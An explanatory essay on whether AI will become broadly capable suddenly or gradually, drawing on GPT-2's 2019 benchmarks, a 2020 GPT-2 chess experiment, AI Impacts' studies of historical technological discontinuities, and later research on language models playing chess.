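# Will AI become good at everything suddenly or by small improvements? The "bad at everything, but better than random" question

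## What did "bad at everything, but better than random" describe?

People who forecast AI disagree about how it will become good at everything, if it ever does. Some expect a system that handles almost any mental task well to appear soon after systems that could not. Others expect many small improvements, with each system a little less bad than the one before. The answer affects how much warning people get and how much they can learn from weak systems about the strong ones that follow.

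In early 2020, a commenter on LessWrong, an online forum whose members often discuss the future of AI, described a concern that "GPT-2 is bad at everything, but better than random", and said people were wondering how long it would be until something good at everything came along. GPT-2 was a program that the research company OpenAI had announced in February 2019. The comment was an aside in an argument about chess, but its claim about GPT-2 is fairly exact, and the program's published test scores are detailed enough to check it.

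### Some terms

GPT-2 is a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a very long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) introduced the system in four sizes, from 117 million to about 1.5 billion parameters. Strictly, the name GPT-2 refers only to the largest.

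The network works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list (50,257 of them in GPT-2's case). Given a stretch of text, it computes the probability that each token on the list comes next. During training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that came next in the text, then adjusts all the parameters to make that token slightly more probable. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. To make the trained network write, a program picks a likely next token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. A language model can therefore attempt any task that someone can write as text to be continued, such as a question followed by "A:".

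Training loss is the average error of these predictions, and training consists of pushing it down. For a text of n tokens, s₁ to sₙ, it is

loss = −(1/n) × Σ log p(sᵢ | s₁, …, sᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. Perfect prediction gives a loss of 0. A network that spread its bets evenly over all 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8 (the natural logarithm of 50,257). Researchers often quote the exponential of the loss instead, under the name perplexity. A perplexity of 8.6 means that the model is about as unsure as someone choosing evenly among 8.6 words.

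Loss is hard to relate to the tasks people want done, so researchers also compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Understanding a benchmark score requires knowing its chance baseline, the score that guessing or a trivial rule would get. "Better than random" means above this baseline. The baseline is 50% for questions with two possible answers and 10% for questions with ten. Guessing gets almost nothing on open questions, so researchers may instead use a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer.

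Chess players have their own measure, the Elo rating. It is a scale of playing strength on which the difference in points between two players predicts the score. If A is rated D points above B, A's expected score per game, with a win worth 1 and a draw worth ½, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A player with a 100-point lead in Elo rating is expected to score 64%, and one with a 400-point lead 91%. The scale has no natural zero. Even a program that picks legal moves at random would have an Elo rating, though a very low one.

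### The chess experiment

The argument on LessWrong began with Slate Star Codex's *A Very Unlikely Chess Game*, a blog post by the writer Scott Alexander from 6 January 2020. Alexander had argued the year before that GPT-2 was a general pattern recogniser, not just an essay generator, and that people could try it on any problem they could turn into text. Gwern Branwen, a writer and researcher who was testing the limits of this idea, had already trained GPT-2 to produce poems, and then folk tunes in a notation that writes music as letters. In December 2019 Alexander asked Branwen about chess. Millions of chess games are already recorded as text. Branwen passed the idea to his collaborator Shawn Presser, a programmer, who had something working within a week.

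Presser trained the 1.5-billion-parameter version on more than three million games between players rated above 2000, meaning strong amateurs and better. Each line of the training text gave the result, the two players' ratings and then the moves. Training took 24 hours on 140 of Google's specialised AI chips. The network was never given a board or the rules. To get a move, Presser entered the game so far, had the network continue the text, and used a filter to discard illegal moves.

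He also wrote high ratings for both players and a win for Black into the header. That helped because, as a Slate Star Codex reader pointed out, the program was only predicting how the game would continue. If its opponent blundered, it might reasonably predict that both players would blunder. The header made it more likely to predict good moves.

Alexander, who says he plays once every couple of years, took White. GPT-2 kept the game close for twelve moves, then moved its queen to a5, where Alexander's queen took it. A commenter called ggreer ran the game through a chess engine and worked out what had probably gone wrong. In many games with similar openings, a black queen moving to a5 gives check to the white king, still on its starting square, e1. Here Alexander had castled and then put his queen on e1, so the usual move lost Black's queen. Alexander blundered a rook three moves later but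 gave checkmate on move 26.

ggreer also played the program himself. He won the first game in 29 moves. In the second he had the black pieces and stood slightly worse when the rented computer cut out, and the players agreed a draw.

That is thin evidence for a rating, and Alexander's post gives none, but it is enough to support "bad at everything, but better than random." The program was bad at chess because it lost to someone who plays every couple of years. It was better than random because it reached a level middlegame, which a program picking legal moves at random does not do. Newsweek's *OpenAI Text Generator GPT-2 Creates Video Game Walkthrough* used an even lower standard, reporting that GPT-2 could eventually complete a full game after hours of training.

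Presser's program was the result of a few days' work by one programmer, so its bad play was little evidence of what the design could do. Branwen thought there were easy ways to make it much better. The network had to rebuild the position from the list of moves every time it chose one, whereas even MuZero, a much stronger game-playing program, is given the whole state of the game at each move. Putting the position into the training text next to each move might help a lot. Some months earlier, a hobbyist had trained GPT-2 on a billion moves in a simpler notation, and Presser judged that version better than his own because it could apparently reach move 40 without a blunder. Later language models played far better chess than either.

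### The thread on LessWrong

A LessWrong member called George was unimpressed. He argued that a network with enough parameters can learn basically anything, as long as someone can put the inputs and outputs into a form it accepts. Networks with a ten-thousandth of GPT-2's parameters had already learned chess, so he wasn't surprised that GPT-2 could learn some too. He said good play after little training would have impressed him, but GPT-2 had trained for hours or days and still played poorly. George reckoned that he could train an equal of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, within minutes on one consumer graphics card. He thought GPT-2 was worthless if it lost 99% of its games to a program like that.

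George also argued that a single network design that copes with chess, music and poetry is of little interest when architecture search can quickly find a better design for each. Architecture search methods automatically try out many network designs and keep whichever suits the task.

The other commenter did not defend GPT-2's chess. They would have said "surprised" rather than "amazed", because people are surprised when they learn something that others already knew, and most people do not have an architecture search to hand. They suggested that perhaps George should write a post explaining that GPT-2 can probably do, very badly, anything that consists of moving symbols around, which might include Rubik's cubes but not dancing. They then presented "bad at everything, but better than random" as "the concern", something other people were wondering about. They left open whether a good system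 would arrive suddenly or "bad" would have to give way to "slightly less bad" a thousand times over the next hundred or thousand years.

George replied that nobody had defined "good" and "bad". If "good" meant quick to train, he said, architecture search had been better than GPT-2 at everything since the 1970s. If it meant able to solve the task eventually, any large enough network qualified. The commenter asked how long "eventually" was, and whether it could mean ten years. A computer could also solve chess by working through every possible game, the commenter said, but nobody does this because it would take too long. George answered that this was his point, and that any claim that a system can learn something needs to include an accuracy and a training time.

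I think — or rather, the chess game suggests — that he was right about this and a bit quick elsewhere.

A large network can represent a skill, but training on a finite set of games may not find the right parameters, and the parameters it finds may not work in positions the games did not contain. The queen on a5 is a small example. George's figures for training Deep Blue's equal were also estimates, and the thread has no measurements to support them.

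The commenter's second alternative also combines two separate questions, how big the improvements are and how quickly they come, by assuming that small steps are slow. A thousand improvements over a thousand years is one a year, and over a hundred years it is about one every five weeks. At one a day, they would take less than three years, and people living through them might well call the result sudden.

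### GPT-2's scores

The 2019 paper is much better evidence for the "everything" in the phrase than a chess game is. Radford and colleagues trained their models on 40 gigabytes of text from about 8 million web pages. They chose pages that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to and that other users had rated at least modestly well. They then tested the models on a range of standard benchmarks without further training on any of them, which researchers call zero-shot testing. The only help the models got was in the wording of the text they had to continue.

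To get a summary from GPT-2, the researchers put "TL;DR:" (internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read") after a news article and kept the first three sentences the model produced. On ROUGE, which measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary, GPT-2 averaged 21.40. Three sentences picked at random from the article averaged 20.98, and the best system of the time averaged 32.75. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2 fell to 15.03, below the random sentences. Its output resembled summaries but often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash.

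GPT-2 answered 4.1% of factual questions correctly. A rule that gave the most common answer for each type of question (such as who, what or where) got 1.0%, and systems that could look up answers in documents got 30 to 50%. GPT-2 correctly named the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but wrongly gave California as the largest US state by land mass. Alec Radford, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right. He had first reported 17, which included three he thought he should have got.

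The Winograd Schema Challenge tests common sense with ambiguous sentences. One example is "the trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", where the task is to say what "it" refers to. Random guessing between the two candidates would score 50%. GPT-2 scored 70.7%, seven points above the previous best.

These numbers are on different scales, so it helps to ask what share of the gap between baseline and good performance the model had closed:

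share of gap closed = (score − baseline) / (good score − baseline)

For summaries, the share is 0.42 / 11.77, or about 4%. A share of 0% means no better than the trivial baseline, 100% means as good as the chosen standard, and a negative share means worse than the baseline.

| Task | Baseline | GPT-2 | Good score | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries (average ROUGE) | 20.98 (three random sentences) | 21.40 | 32.75 (best system) | about 4% |
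| Factual questions | 1.0% (most common answer) | 4.1% | 30–50% (systems with document search) | about 6–11% |
| Winograd schemas | 50% (guessing) | 70.7% | 100% (perfect) | about 41% |
| Missing common noun in a children's book | 10% (guessing among ten) | 93.3% | 100% (perfect) | about 93% |

The shares depend heavily on what goes into the formula. With Radford's own 14%, GPT-2 had closed about a quarter of the gap on factual questions. The Winograd test has only 273 items, so luck could move the score by some five points either way, which would put the share anywhere from roughly 30% to a little over 50%. Summaries are the worst case, because whether GPT-2 was "better than random" depends on which trivial rule it is compared with. Taking the first three sentences of a news article is hardly more sophisticated than taking three at random, but it scores 31.55, ten points above GPT-2.

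Two more tasks do not fit the table because Radford and colleagues gave no baseline for them. One is reading comprehension, in which GPT-2 answered questions about a passage. It scored 55 on F1, which measures how closely the words of an answer match those of the reference answer, while people score 89. If the baseline were zero, GPT-2 would have closed 62% of the gap, and any higher baseline would lower that figure. Some of its success came from crude habits, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the passage.

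The remaining task was translation, scored with BLEU. BLEU rates a machine's translation from 0 to 100 by the proportion of its one- to four-word sequences that also occur in a human translation of the same text, and marks down output that is too short. From English to French, GPT-2 got 5 BLEU, slightly worse than replacing each word using an automatically built dictionary. From French to English it got 11.5, against 33.5 for the best system that had learned without paired translations. Both scores were bad, but the researchers were surprised that GPT-2 could translate at all, because they had tried to remove all non-English pages from its training text and found only 10 megabytes of French left in it.

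"Bad at everything" is wrong for the tasks at the other end of the table. GPT-2 beat the previous best results on seven of eight benchmarks of language modelling, which means predicting text. One of these, LAMBADA, tests prediction of the last word of a passage, which people can guess only if they have read much of what came before. GPT-2 improved the best perplexity on it from 99.8 to 8.6. It may even have been better than people at next-word prediction. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* cites a 2020 neuroscience study in which GPT-2's first guess at the next word was right 36% of the time, compared with 28% for the combined guess of 50 people. This skill may have been overlooked because few people have any use for it on its own.

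"Better than random" also has exceptions, and Radford and colleagues expected more of them than they had measured. They wrote that there were "undoubtedly many practical tasks" on which GPT-2 was still no better than random, and called its zero-shot performance far from usable. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus looked for such failures in January 2020. It would be more accurate to say that GPT-2 was excellent at predicting text, middling at a few similar tasks, barely better than a trivial rule at several others, and worse than such a rule at some.

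### One model, or one design trained again for each task

The GPT-2 that summarised news and the GPT-2 that played chess were different trained networks. Radford and colleagues trained one model on web pages and gave it every task. Presser trained the same design on chess, and Branwen trained it on poems and, separately, on folk tunes. Alexander asked how impressed people should be that "the same AI" could play chess, write poems and compose folk tunes, but the three networks mainly shared a design.

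George's objection applies mainly to the chess. If every new task needs its own training run, it is fair to ask how long the run takes and whether another design would learn the task faster. By that standard, GPT-2 was a poor way to get a chess program, and nobody in the thread claimed otherwise.

George's objection has less force against the paper. The reading-comprehension benchmark came with more than 127,000 example questions and answers for training. GPT-2 used none of them and still matched or beat three of the four baseline systems that had. Once trained, the model needed no extra training time for each further task. George could still object to how much training it needed in the first place, and early experiments by Radford and colleagues gave him some support. Large models that picked up tasks from plain text prediction learned them much more slowly than models trained on the tasks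 directly. But the slower method produced one network that could attempt tasks nobody had prepared it for, and people worried about "something that is good at everything" were presumably worried about a network of that sort.

The paper also gave some reason to expect improvement. All four models were still underfitting their training text, meaning they could still learn more from it, and their loss on text held back from training was still falling with more training. Larger models also tended to score higher. On the factual questions, the smallest model did no better than the trivial rule, while the largest, with thirteen times as many parameters, answered about five times as many correctly.

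## What counts as sudden, and how often has technology jumped?

Because the size of the steps and the speed at which they follow one another can vary separately, the LessWrong commenter's two alternatives are only two of four:

| | Steps come quickly | Steps come slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Large steps | One or two breakthroughs within a year turn a bad system into a good one | A breakthrough comes every few decades, with little progress in between |
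| Small steps | A thousand small improvements come within a few years | A thousand small improvements take centuries |

The comment covered the top left and the bottom right. It left out breakthroughs separated by long waits, and many small steps within a few years. In the second case, people who follow AI every week would call the change gradual, while someone who tried a chatbot once and came back three years later would call it sudden. Small, regular steps let people predict the next one, but the faster the steps come, the less time people have to respond.

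Forecasters use the word takeoff for the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, or transforms the economy. A textbook by CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, separates a takeoff's speed from its continuity, so a fast takeoff can still be continuous if progress follows a predictable pattern. The LessWrong essay *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* likewise distinguishes a discontinuous takeoff from one that is fast and continuous. Forecasters' use of "slow" can also differ from everyday use. Tom Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* quotes a definition by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, under which a takeoff is "slow" if world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles over a one-year period.

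### Measuring a jump

To call an advance sudden, people need some idea of what they would otherwise have expected. A discontinuity is a single advance far above the earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate:

discontinuity in years = (new level − level the trend predicted) / earlier yearly rate

Suppose an index of AI ability has been rising by 8 points a year. Six months after the last record, a new system beats it by 12 points. The expected gain was 4 points, so the system is 8 points ahead of the trend. That is a discontinuity of one year of progress at the old rate. If the same 12-point gain had come eighteen months after the last record, it would have matched the trend, and the discontinuity would be zero.

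Long waits therefore cancel out large steps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, from AI Impacts, a research project that studies the future of AI, includes an extreme case. If a technology makes no progress for a hundred years and then makes all the progress expected in that time at once, the formula gives no discontinuity, even though anyone alive at the time would find the change sudden.

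A trend break is a lasting change in the rate of progress, without a jump in level. If the invented index starts to gain 16 points a year instead of 8, it doesn't jump on the day of the change. Ten years later it is 80 points above the old trend, equal to ten years of progress at the old rate, though no single system was far ahead of the one before. General AI models seem to have gone through a trend break in 2024. An older example is the land speed record. According to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), the record's growth rose from 1.8 to 164 miles per hour a year at around the time of the first jet-propelled cars, but no single record was more than ten years ahead of the average trend over the whole history.

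The formula's result depends on several choices, including what shape of trend to assume. Suppose a quantity measures 100, 200 and 400 in successive years, then 1,600 in the next. Someone who fits a straight line to the first three points finds an average gain of 150 a year, expects 550, and concludes that the new value is seven years early. Someone who uses a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same space, expects 800 and concludes that it is one year early.

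The steamship Great Eastern is a real case of this. It weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020) compared it with the Royal Navy's largest ships and put it about 400 years ahead of a linear or exponential trend. But the growth of the navy's earlier ships fit a hyperbola better, a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date, and on that curve the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola also predicts infinitely large ships by the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the Great Eastern for about forty years.

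The choice of measure can matter even more. The first telegraph cable across the Atlantic, in 1858, took 16 hours to send 98 words. AI Impacts counted this as 2,085 years of progress at once for a 140-character message, but a ship was still faster for messages of more than about 1,400 words. Nuclear weapons were a huge jump in energy per kilogram of explosive but not clearly any improvement in energy per dollar. For AI, Davidson distinguishes between how fast its abilities grow and how fast it changes the world. Regulation or a shortage of equipment could delay those changes for decades after AI has the abilities to make them.

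How sudden progress looks also depends on how often people measure it. The record height for a structure took seven thousand years to rise from five metres to 13. The Egyptians then raised it to 146.5 metres in about a century, with five pyramids in a row. Someone who checked once a century would see one enormous jump, and someone who checked every ten years would see several smaller ones. Most people see AI systems only when a company releases them, so a company that releases models yearly will seem to make bigger jumps than one that releases them monthly, even if both improve at the same rate internally.

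### AI Impacts' search for jumps

AI Impacts wanted to know how often technologies jump, as a starting point for guessing whether AI will. Its researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. Discover magazine reported that they also offered $50 to $500 for strong historical cases. They collected about ninety suggestions but did not finish investigating about fifty of them.

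For each technology, they looked for something measurable with a long enough record. They avoided measures that would jump for boring reasons. Their example was weekly seltzer deliveries to Katja Grace's street from one grocery store, during the period when her household discovered that the store was the cheapest. They generally assumed that a trend was linear or exponential. After one surprising point they kept the old trend, and they switched to a faster one only if the next point was surprising too.

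The researchers counted an advance as a discontinuity if it was at least ten years ahead of the trend, and as a large discontinuity if it was at least a hundred years ahead. Many old records are so sparse or noisy that almost any new point can look far ahead, so a researcher also judged whether each advance clearly departed from a clear trend. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity "robust" if it met this second test.

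They examined 38 trends in 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, 39 of them large. Only 14 were both large and robust. These came from ten events and affected 12 of the 38 trends:

| Year | Event | Measure | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | height of structures | over 1,000 |
| 1858 | Great Eastern | size of ships | about 400 |
| 1858 | first transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 2,085 |
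| 1866 | second transatlantic telegraph | speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun | altitude reached | 227 |
| 1919 | first non-stop transatlantic flight | speed of a military payload | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | longest span | over 100 |
| 1945 | nuclear weapons | energy per weight of explosive | about 7,000 |
| 1957 | intercontinental missile | speed of a military payload | about 500 |
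| 1987 | a new ceramic superconductor | warmest working temperature | 140 |

The clearest cause Grace found was a threshold. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but none could cross the Atlantic without stopping until its range reached about 1,600 miles. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about 30 miles per hour, roughly the record average for an ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the ocean, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as sudden. By 1919, when an aeroplane first had the range, it was about four times as fast as the fastest liner, so sixteen years of steady improvement in aircraft speed showed up in the transatlantic record all at once.

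The missile is an even clearer example. It has no power for most of its flight, so its range depends on its speed. By Grace's rough calculation, it needs about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean at all, while aeroplanes in the 1950s flew at a few hundred. The first missile to get across therefore had to beat the record for crossing speed by centuries of progress at the earlier rate. Anyone tracking the speed of rockets could have seen this coming, so steady progress in one measure can make a jump in another predictable.

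Other jumps had other causes. Nuclear weapons and the 1987 superconductor depended on new physics, and the Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. The Paris Gun, which fired shells 25 miles into the air, may have been built because the German army wanted to frighten Parisians and would accept a small payload and poor accuracy to do so. Perhaps nobody had wanted such a gun earlier. There seems to have been even less reason to build the Great Eastern, a ship that ran at a loss for years before its owners sold it to a company that used it to lay cable.

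Sixteen of the trends tracked single features of products, such as the size of a ship, and these had 73 of the 88 discontinuities. Six tracked how well a product did its main job, and these had two discontinuities, neither of them large. The three trends that came closest to overall value, such as the price of books, had none, although Grace warns that they were hard to measure and some discontinuities may have been missed. It is easier to improve one feature suddenly if the others are allowed to get worse.

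Jumps also tended to coincide with sharp changes in the rate of progress. Such changes occurred in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one coincided with a discontinuity. After the 1987 superconductor, for instance, the record temperature rose by 5.7 degrees a year, up from 0.41. Grace describes the pattern as a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds, a jump is a reason to expect progress to stay fast rather than return to its old pace.

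AI Impacts chose trends that people suspected of jumping, so its figures are roughly an upper limit for technology in general. On average, a trend had a large, robust discontinuity about once in a thousand years of records. These jumps made up 14% of the progress in an average trend. Even so, Grace came to think that large jumps were more common than she had believed.

### Chess programs

Only two of the 38 trends were about AI, and chess was one of them. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* used ratings from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which ran programs against one another on standard computers. The best program on its list had an Elo rating of 1631 at the end of 1984 and 3502 at the end of 2018, an average gain of 55 points a year.

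The largest departure from the trend came in 2008. The top rating had risen by about 57 points a year up to the end of 2007, then rose by 303 in one year. That is 5.3 years of progress at the earlier rate, or a discontinuity of a little over four years. Some of the rise came from the test itself, because the association moved some programs to a faster computer when it added Deep Rybka 3, a strong new program. The average program on the list gained about 120 points, and subtracting those shrinks the discontinuity to about two years.

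The top rating on the list then barely changed until 2013, when it was 3241. Had it followed the old trend of 57 points a year from 2007, it would have been about 3275. So the programs were slightly behind their old trend five years after the most abrupt advance in 34 years of computer chess.

Chess programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to better than any human, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*. The event most people remember is Deep Blue's victory over Garry Kasparov in 1997, but in the Swedish ratings, programs did not pass the highest human rating, Kasparov's 2851, until 2006, when Rybka reached 2902.

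### Go programs and AlphaGo

Go, a board game with far more possible moves per turn than chess, is a better candidate for a jump. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates that programs took more than 30 years to get from beginner to superhuman level. They still ranked as strong amateurs in October 2015, when AlphaGo, a program from Google's AI company DeepMind, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, by five games to none. The president of the British Go Association called this result a "large, sudden jump in strength". In March 2016 AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one.

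AlphaGo searched through possible continuations, as earlier programs did, but used neural networks to keep the search manageable. Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) describe how one network picked out promising moves, so the program could ignore most of the others. Another estimated who was winning in a given position, so the program did not have to search as many moves ahead.

*AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), written on the eve of the Lee match, attributes much of the jump to staff, data and hardware. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on the project, while Facebook had one or two on its own Go program. DeepMind also used a large collection of human games and far more hardware than anyone before. The largest version of AlphaGo ran on 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics chips. In DeepMind's tests it had a rating of 3168, while a version with 48 processors and one graphics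 chip had only 2181. Brundage judged the smaller version to be just slightly better than the best earlier programs. In Brundage's view, DeepMind had compressed several years of ordinary growth in effort and computing power into one project.

The same tests also give reasons to doubt this. Adding a second graphics chip, still modest hardware, raised AlphaGo's rating from 2181 to 2738, more than half of the total gain. Going from eight chips to 280 added fewer than 300 points, even with forty times as many ordinary processors. Facebook's program could use 64 graphics chips but still played at amateur level. Brundage himself notes that AlphaGo beat all earlier programs even with its search turned off. Hardware mattered, but DeepMind also had a method that made much better use of it.

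Later versions support the same conclusion. The AlphaGo that beat Lee was rated 3739 and ran on 48 of Google's specialised AI chips. By May 2017 DeepMind had a version rated 4858 that ran on four. These ratings come largely from games between versions of the same program, which may exaggerate the differences, but the improvement did not come from using more chips during play.

Nobody has a good estimate of how many years early AlphaGo was, because the earlier rate of progress is so uncertain. The website computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* plots results against human players, with a warning that the hardware ranges from dual-core laptops in 2014 to AlphaGo's 1,202 processors in 2015. Brundage guessed that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of schedule. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in Go programs and predicted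 superhuman play within four years, which was off by about one year. Rémi Coulom, who wrote one of the best earlier programs, had expected it to take another ten years.

The progress after the jump looks more dramatic than the jump itself. Between October 2015 and October 2017, AlphaGo's rating rose by about 2,000 points, or 1,000 a year, compared with 55 a year for chess programs over three decades. The gain came through a series of versions, each well ahead of the last, so it is closer to a trend break than to a single leap. Within two years, Go programs went from beating a European champion to playing at a level no human could approach.

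### The 2012 ImageNet result

The other AI trend that AI Impacts studied was image recognition. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs, and from 2010 researchers competed each year to write programs that could label them. The best entry mislabelled 28.2% of the images in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet mislabelled 16.4%, while every other team mislabelled more than 25%. Many researchers switched to neural networks as a result.

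AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* gives three sizes for this jump, depending on how progress is measured. The error rate had fallen by 2.4 percentage points in the year before AlexNet and then fell by 9.4, which is 3.9 years of progress in one year, or a discontinuity of about three years. But a constant fall in percentage points is an odd thing to expect, because cutting errors from 50% to 49% is surely easier than cutting them from 2% to 1%. The discontinuity is four years if progress is measured by the logarithm of the error rate, and six if it is measured by 1 divided by the error rate.

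All three methods give less than ten years, but each relies on a trend drawn from only two points. If the 2011 winner had improved on 2010 by half as much, the first method would give nearly eight years instead of three. The result is very weak evidence about whether AlexNet was a surprise relative to a longer trend, because the contest had only two earlier years of results.

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports an error rate of about 4.5% by 2015, slightly better than a trained human's. Measured in halvings per year, the error rate fell more than four times as fast after 2012 as between 2010 and 2011. Programs took three years to go from untrained to trained human performance on ImageNet, compared with decades in chess and Go.

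### A base rate for general AI

None of the three AI cases has a clear discontinuity of ten years or more, and an older AI Impacts page, *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, treats the default chance of a large jump as quite low. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly what the commenter meant by something good at everything.) Taken at face value, a rate of one large, robust jump per thousand years of records gives any one trend about a 1% chance of such a jump in a decade.

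Three cases are too few to add much to this. In AI Impacts' sample, 32% of trends had at least one large, robust jump. If AI fields had such jumps just as often, there would still be about a 31% chance that none of the three had one.

The kind of measure probably matters more. "Good at everything" is about as broad as a measure can be, and in the historical cases the broad measures jumped least, which is evidence for gradual progress. But the transatlantic records jumped because a technology was useless for the purpose until it passed a threshold, and some kinds of work may be like that. A system that makes a serious mistake every hour may be no use for a job that takes a week, even if it does everything else well. If the mistakes become rare enough, the job could go from impossible to easy while every underlying skill improves smoothly.

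Some people argue that software is different because algorithms need no factories and so could in principle advance very quickly, according to an article from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. An idea that improves a program can be in use the same day, whereas a longer bridge takes years to build. AI Impacts reviewed various arguments that general AI would be an exception to the historical pattern and found them "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

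The biggest obstacle to applying this base rate to AI may be that AI Impacts measures jumps in years of ordinary progress. Its ten-year threshold is sensible for bridges, which change little in ten years of ordinary progress. At chess's rate of 57 rating points a year, a program only four years ahead of the trend would score about 79% against the one people expected. AlphaGo gained 1,000 points a year between 2015 and 2017. At that rate, a program one year ahead of the trend would win more than 99% of its games against the expected one, but AI Impacts would not count the advance as a discontinuity.

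## How did language models' chess improve after 2020?

Scott Alexander beat a version of GPT-2 that Shawn Presser had trained specifically on chess games. A model that is "good at everything" would have to play without such specialized training. In September 2023, people on the internet quickly discovered that gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI had designed to write ordinary English, could play chess quite well.

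In *Playing chess with large language models* (2023), the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini prompted the model much as Presser had prompted GPT-2, giving it the moves so far under a header that named two highly rated players, Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen. The model played at least a few thousand moves, none of them illegal, and beat Carlini, a casual player. GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship chat model at the time, could not finish a game against him without several illegal moves.

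A widely shared tweet put gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct at around 1800 Elo, according to *Debunking the Chessboard*, a post about trying to reproduce the result. ChessBenchLLM's regularly updated table, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, puts it lower, at 1643 after 118 games, which is the level of a decent amateur. ChessBenchLLM shows each model the position and the moves so far, and allows one retry after an illegal move before declaring the game lost. A few opponents with fixed ratings anchor the scale. A program that picks legal moves at random is rated 400, the lowest rating possible on the chess site Lichess. Maia-1100 and Maia-1900, two networks that imitate human players of different strengths, are rated 1628 and 1816.

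Like Presser's GPT-2, the model was predicting text rather than playing to win. When Carlini opened with the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on move two, the model brought out its own king, as people do when they recognize the joke. Carlini also gave it chess puzzles from real games, then replaced the earlier moves with legal but absurd ones that led to the same positions. The model solved only half as many puzzles with the absurd moves. Perhaps those moves led it to predict more weak play, or perhaps it could no longer tell where the pieces were.

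### Does a language model keep track of the board?

Small networks are easier to examine. Adam Karvonen, an independent researcher, trained one with 50 million parameters, a thirtieth of GPT-2's size, to predict the next character in records of chess games. It never received a board or the rules, yet it reached about 1300 Elo. Karvonen then trained a simple classifier to identify the piece on each square from the network's internal activity, and the classifier was right for about 99% of squares. To test whether the network used this information, Karvonen edited the activity to delete a piece, and the network mostly chose moves that were legal on the altered board.

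Karvonen's network also had trouble with strange games. After twenty random opening moves, its win rate against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a leading chess engine, fell from about 70% to 17%. Random openings don't always narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker player, since one setting of Stockfish beat a weaker one 81.2% of the time with or without them. Karvonen had found a pattern of activity in the network that tracked the players' skill, and strengthening it raised the win rate from 17% to 43%. So about half of the drop seems to have come from imitating bad players. Carlini's model may have done the same, though nobody has looked inside it.

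In large general models, any internal representation of the board seems much less reliable in unfamiliar positions. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for a move in 1,500 positions. A third were common openings, a third came from random legal play, and the rest had pieces placed on random squares. With little or no reasoning, GPT-3.5 proposed illegal moves in 74.7% of positions, GPT-4o in 41.5% and GPT-5 in 33.8%. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings but 51.6% of the positions with randomly placed pieces. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the rates were 2.2% and 72%. The chess network Leela Chess Zero made no illegal moves.

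The rules are the same in every position, so a model that had fully learned them should not break them more often when the pieces are arranged unusually. Extra reasoning helped GPT-5 a lot, but in the scattered positions its average move still weakened its position about as much as losing a knight or bishop would. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on the same positions, so move quality is harder to judge than the illegal moves.

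### Why did later chat models play worse?

For most of the next two years, newer models played worse than gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. In 2024 Maxim Saplin, an independent researcher, had chat models play Black against a program that chose random legal moves. The models could ask for the board and a list of legal moves before choosing. None of them won a game, whereas the random program won 10.5% of its games as White against a copy of itself.

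*LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), the larger version of this test, included 29 models without special training in reasoning. They won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 72% by failing to follow the game's instructions. Models that did follow the instructions mostly shuffled pieces until the game reached its length limit. GPT-4o drew 90% of its games.

A blogger called Dynomight brought the puzzle to wider attention in November 2024. Hackaday's *Playing Chess Against LLMs And The Mystery Of Instruct Models* (2024) describes how Dynomight tested a range of models against Stockfish on its lower settings. Only gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was competitive. Dynomight wondered whether chat training had destroyed the skill in the other models, whether gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct had been trained on more chess, whether its design was different, or whether chess was too small a share of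 the other models' training text.

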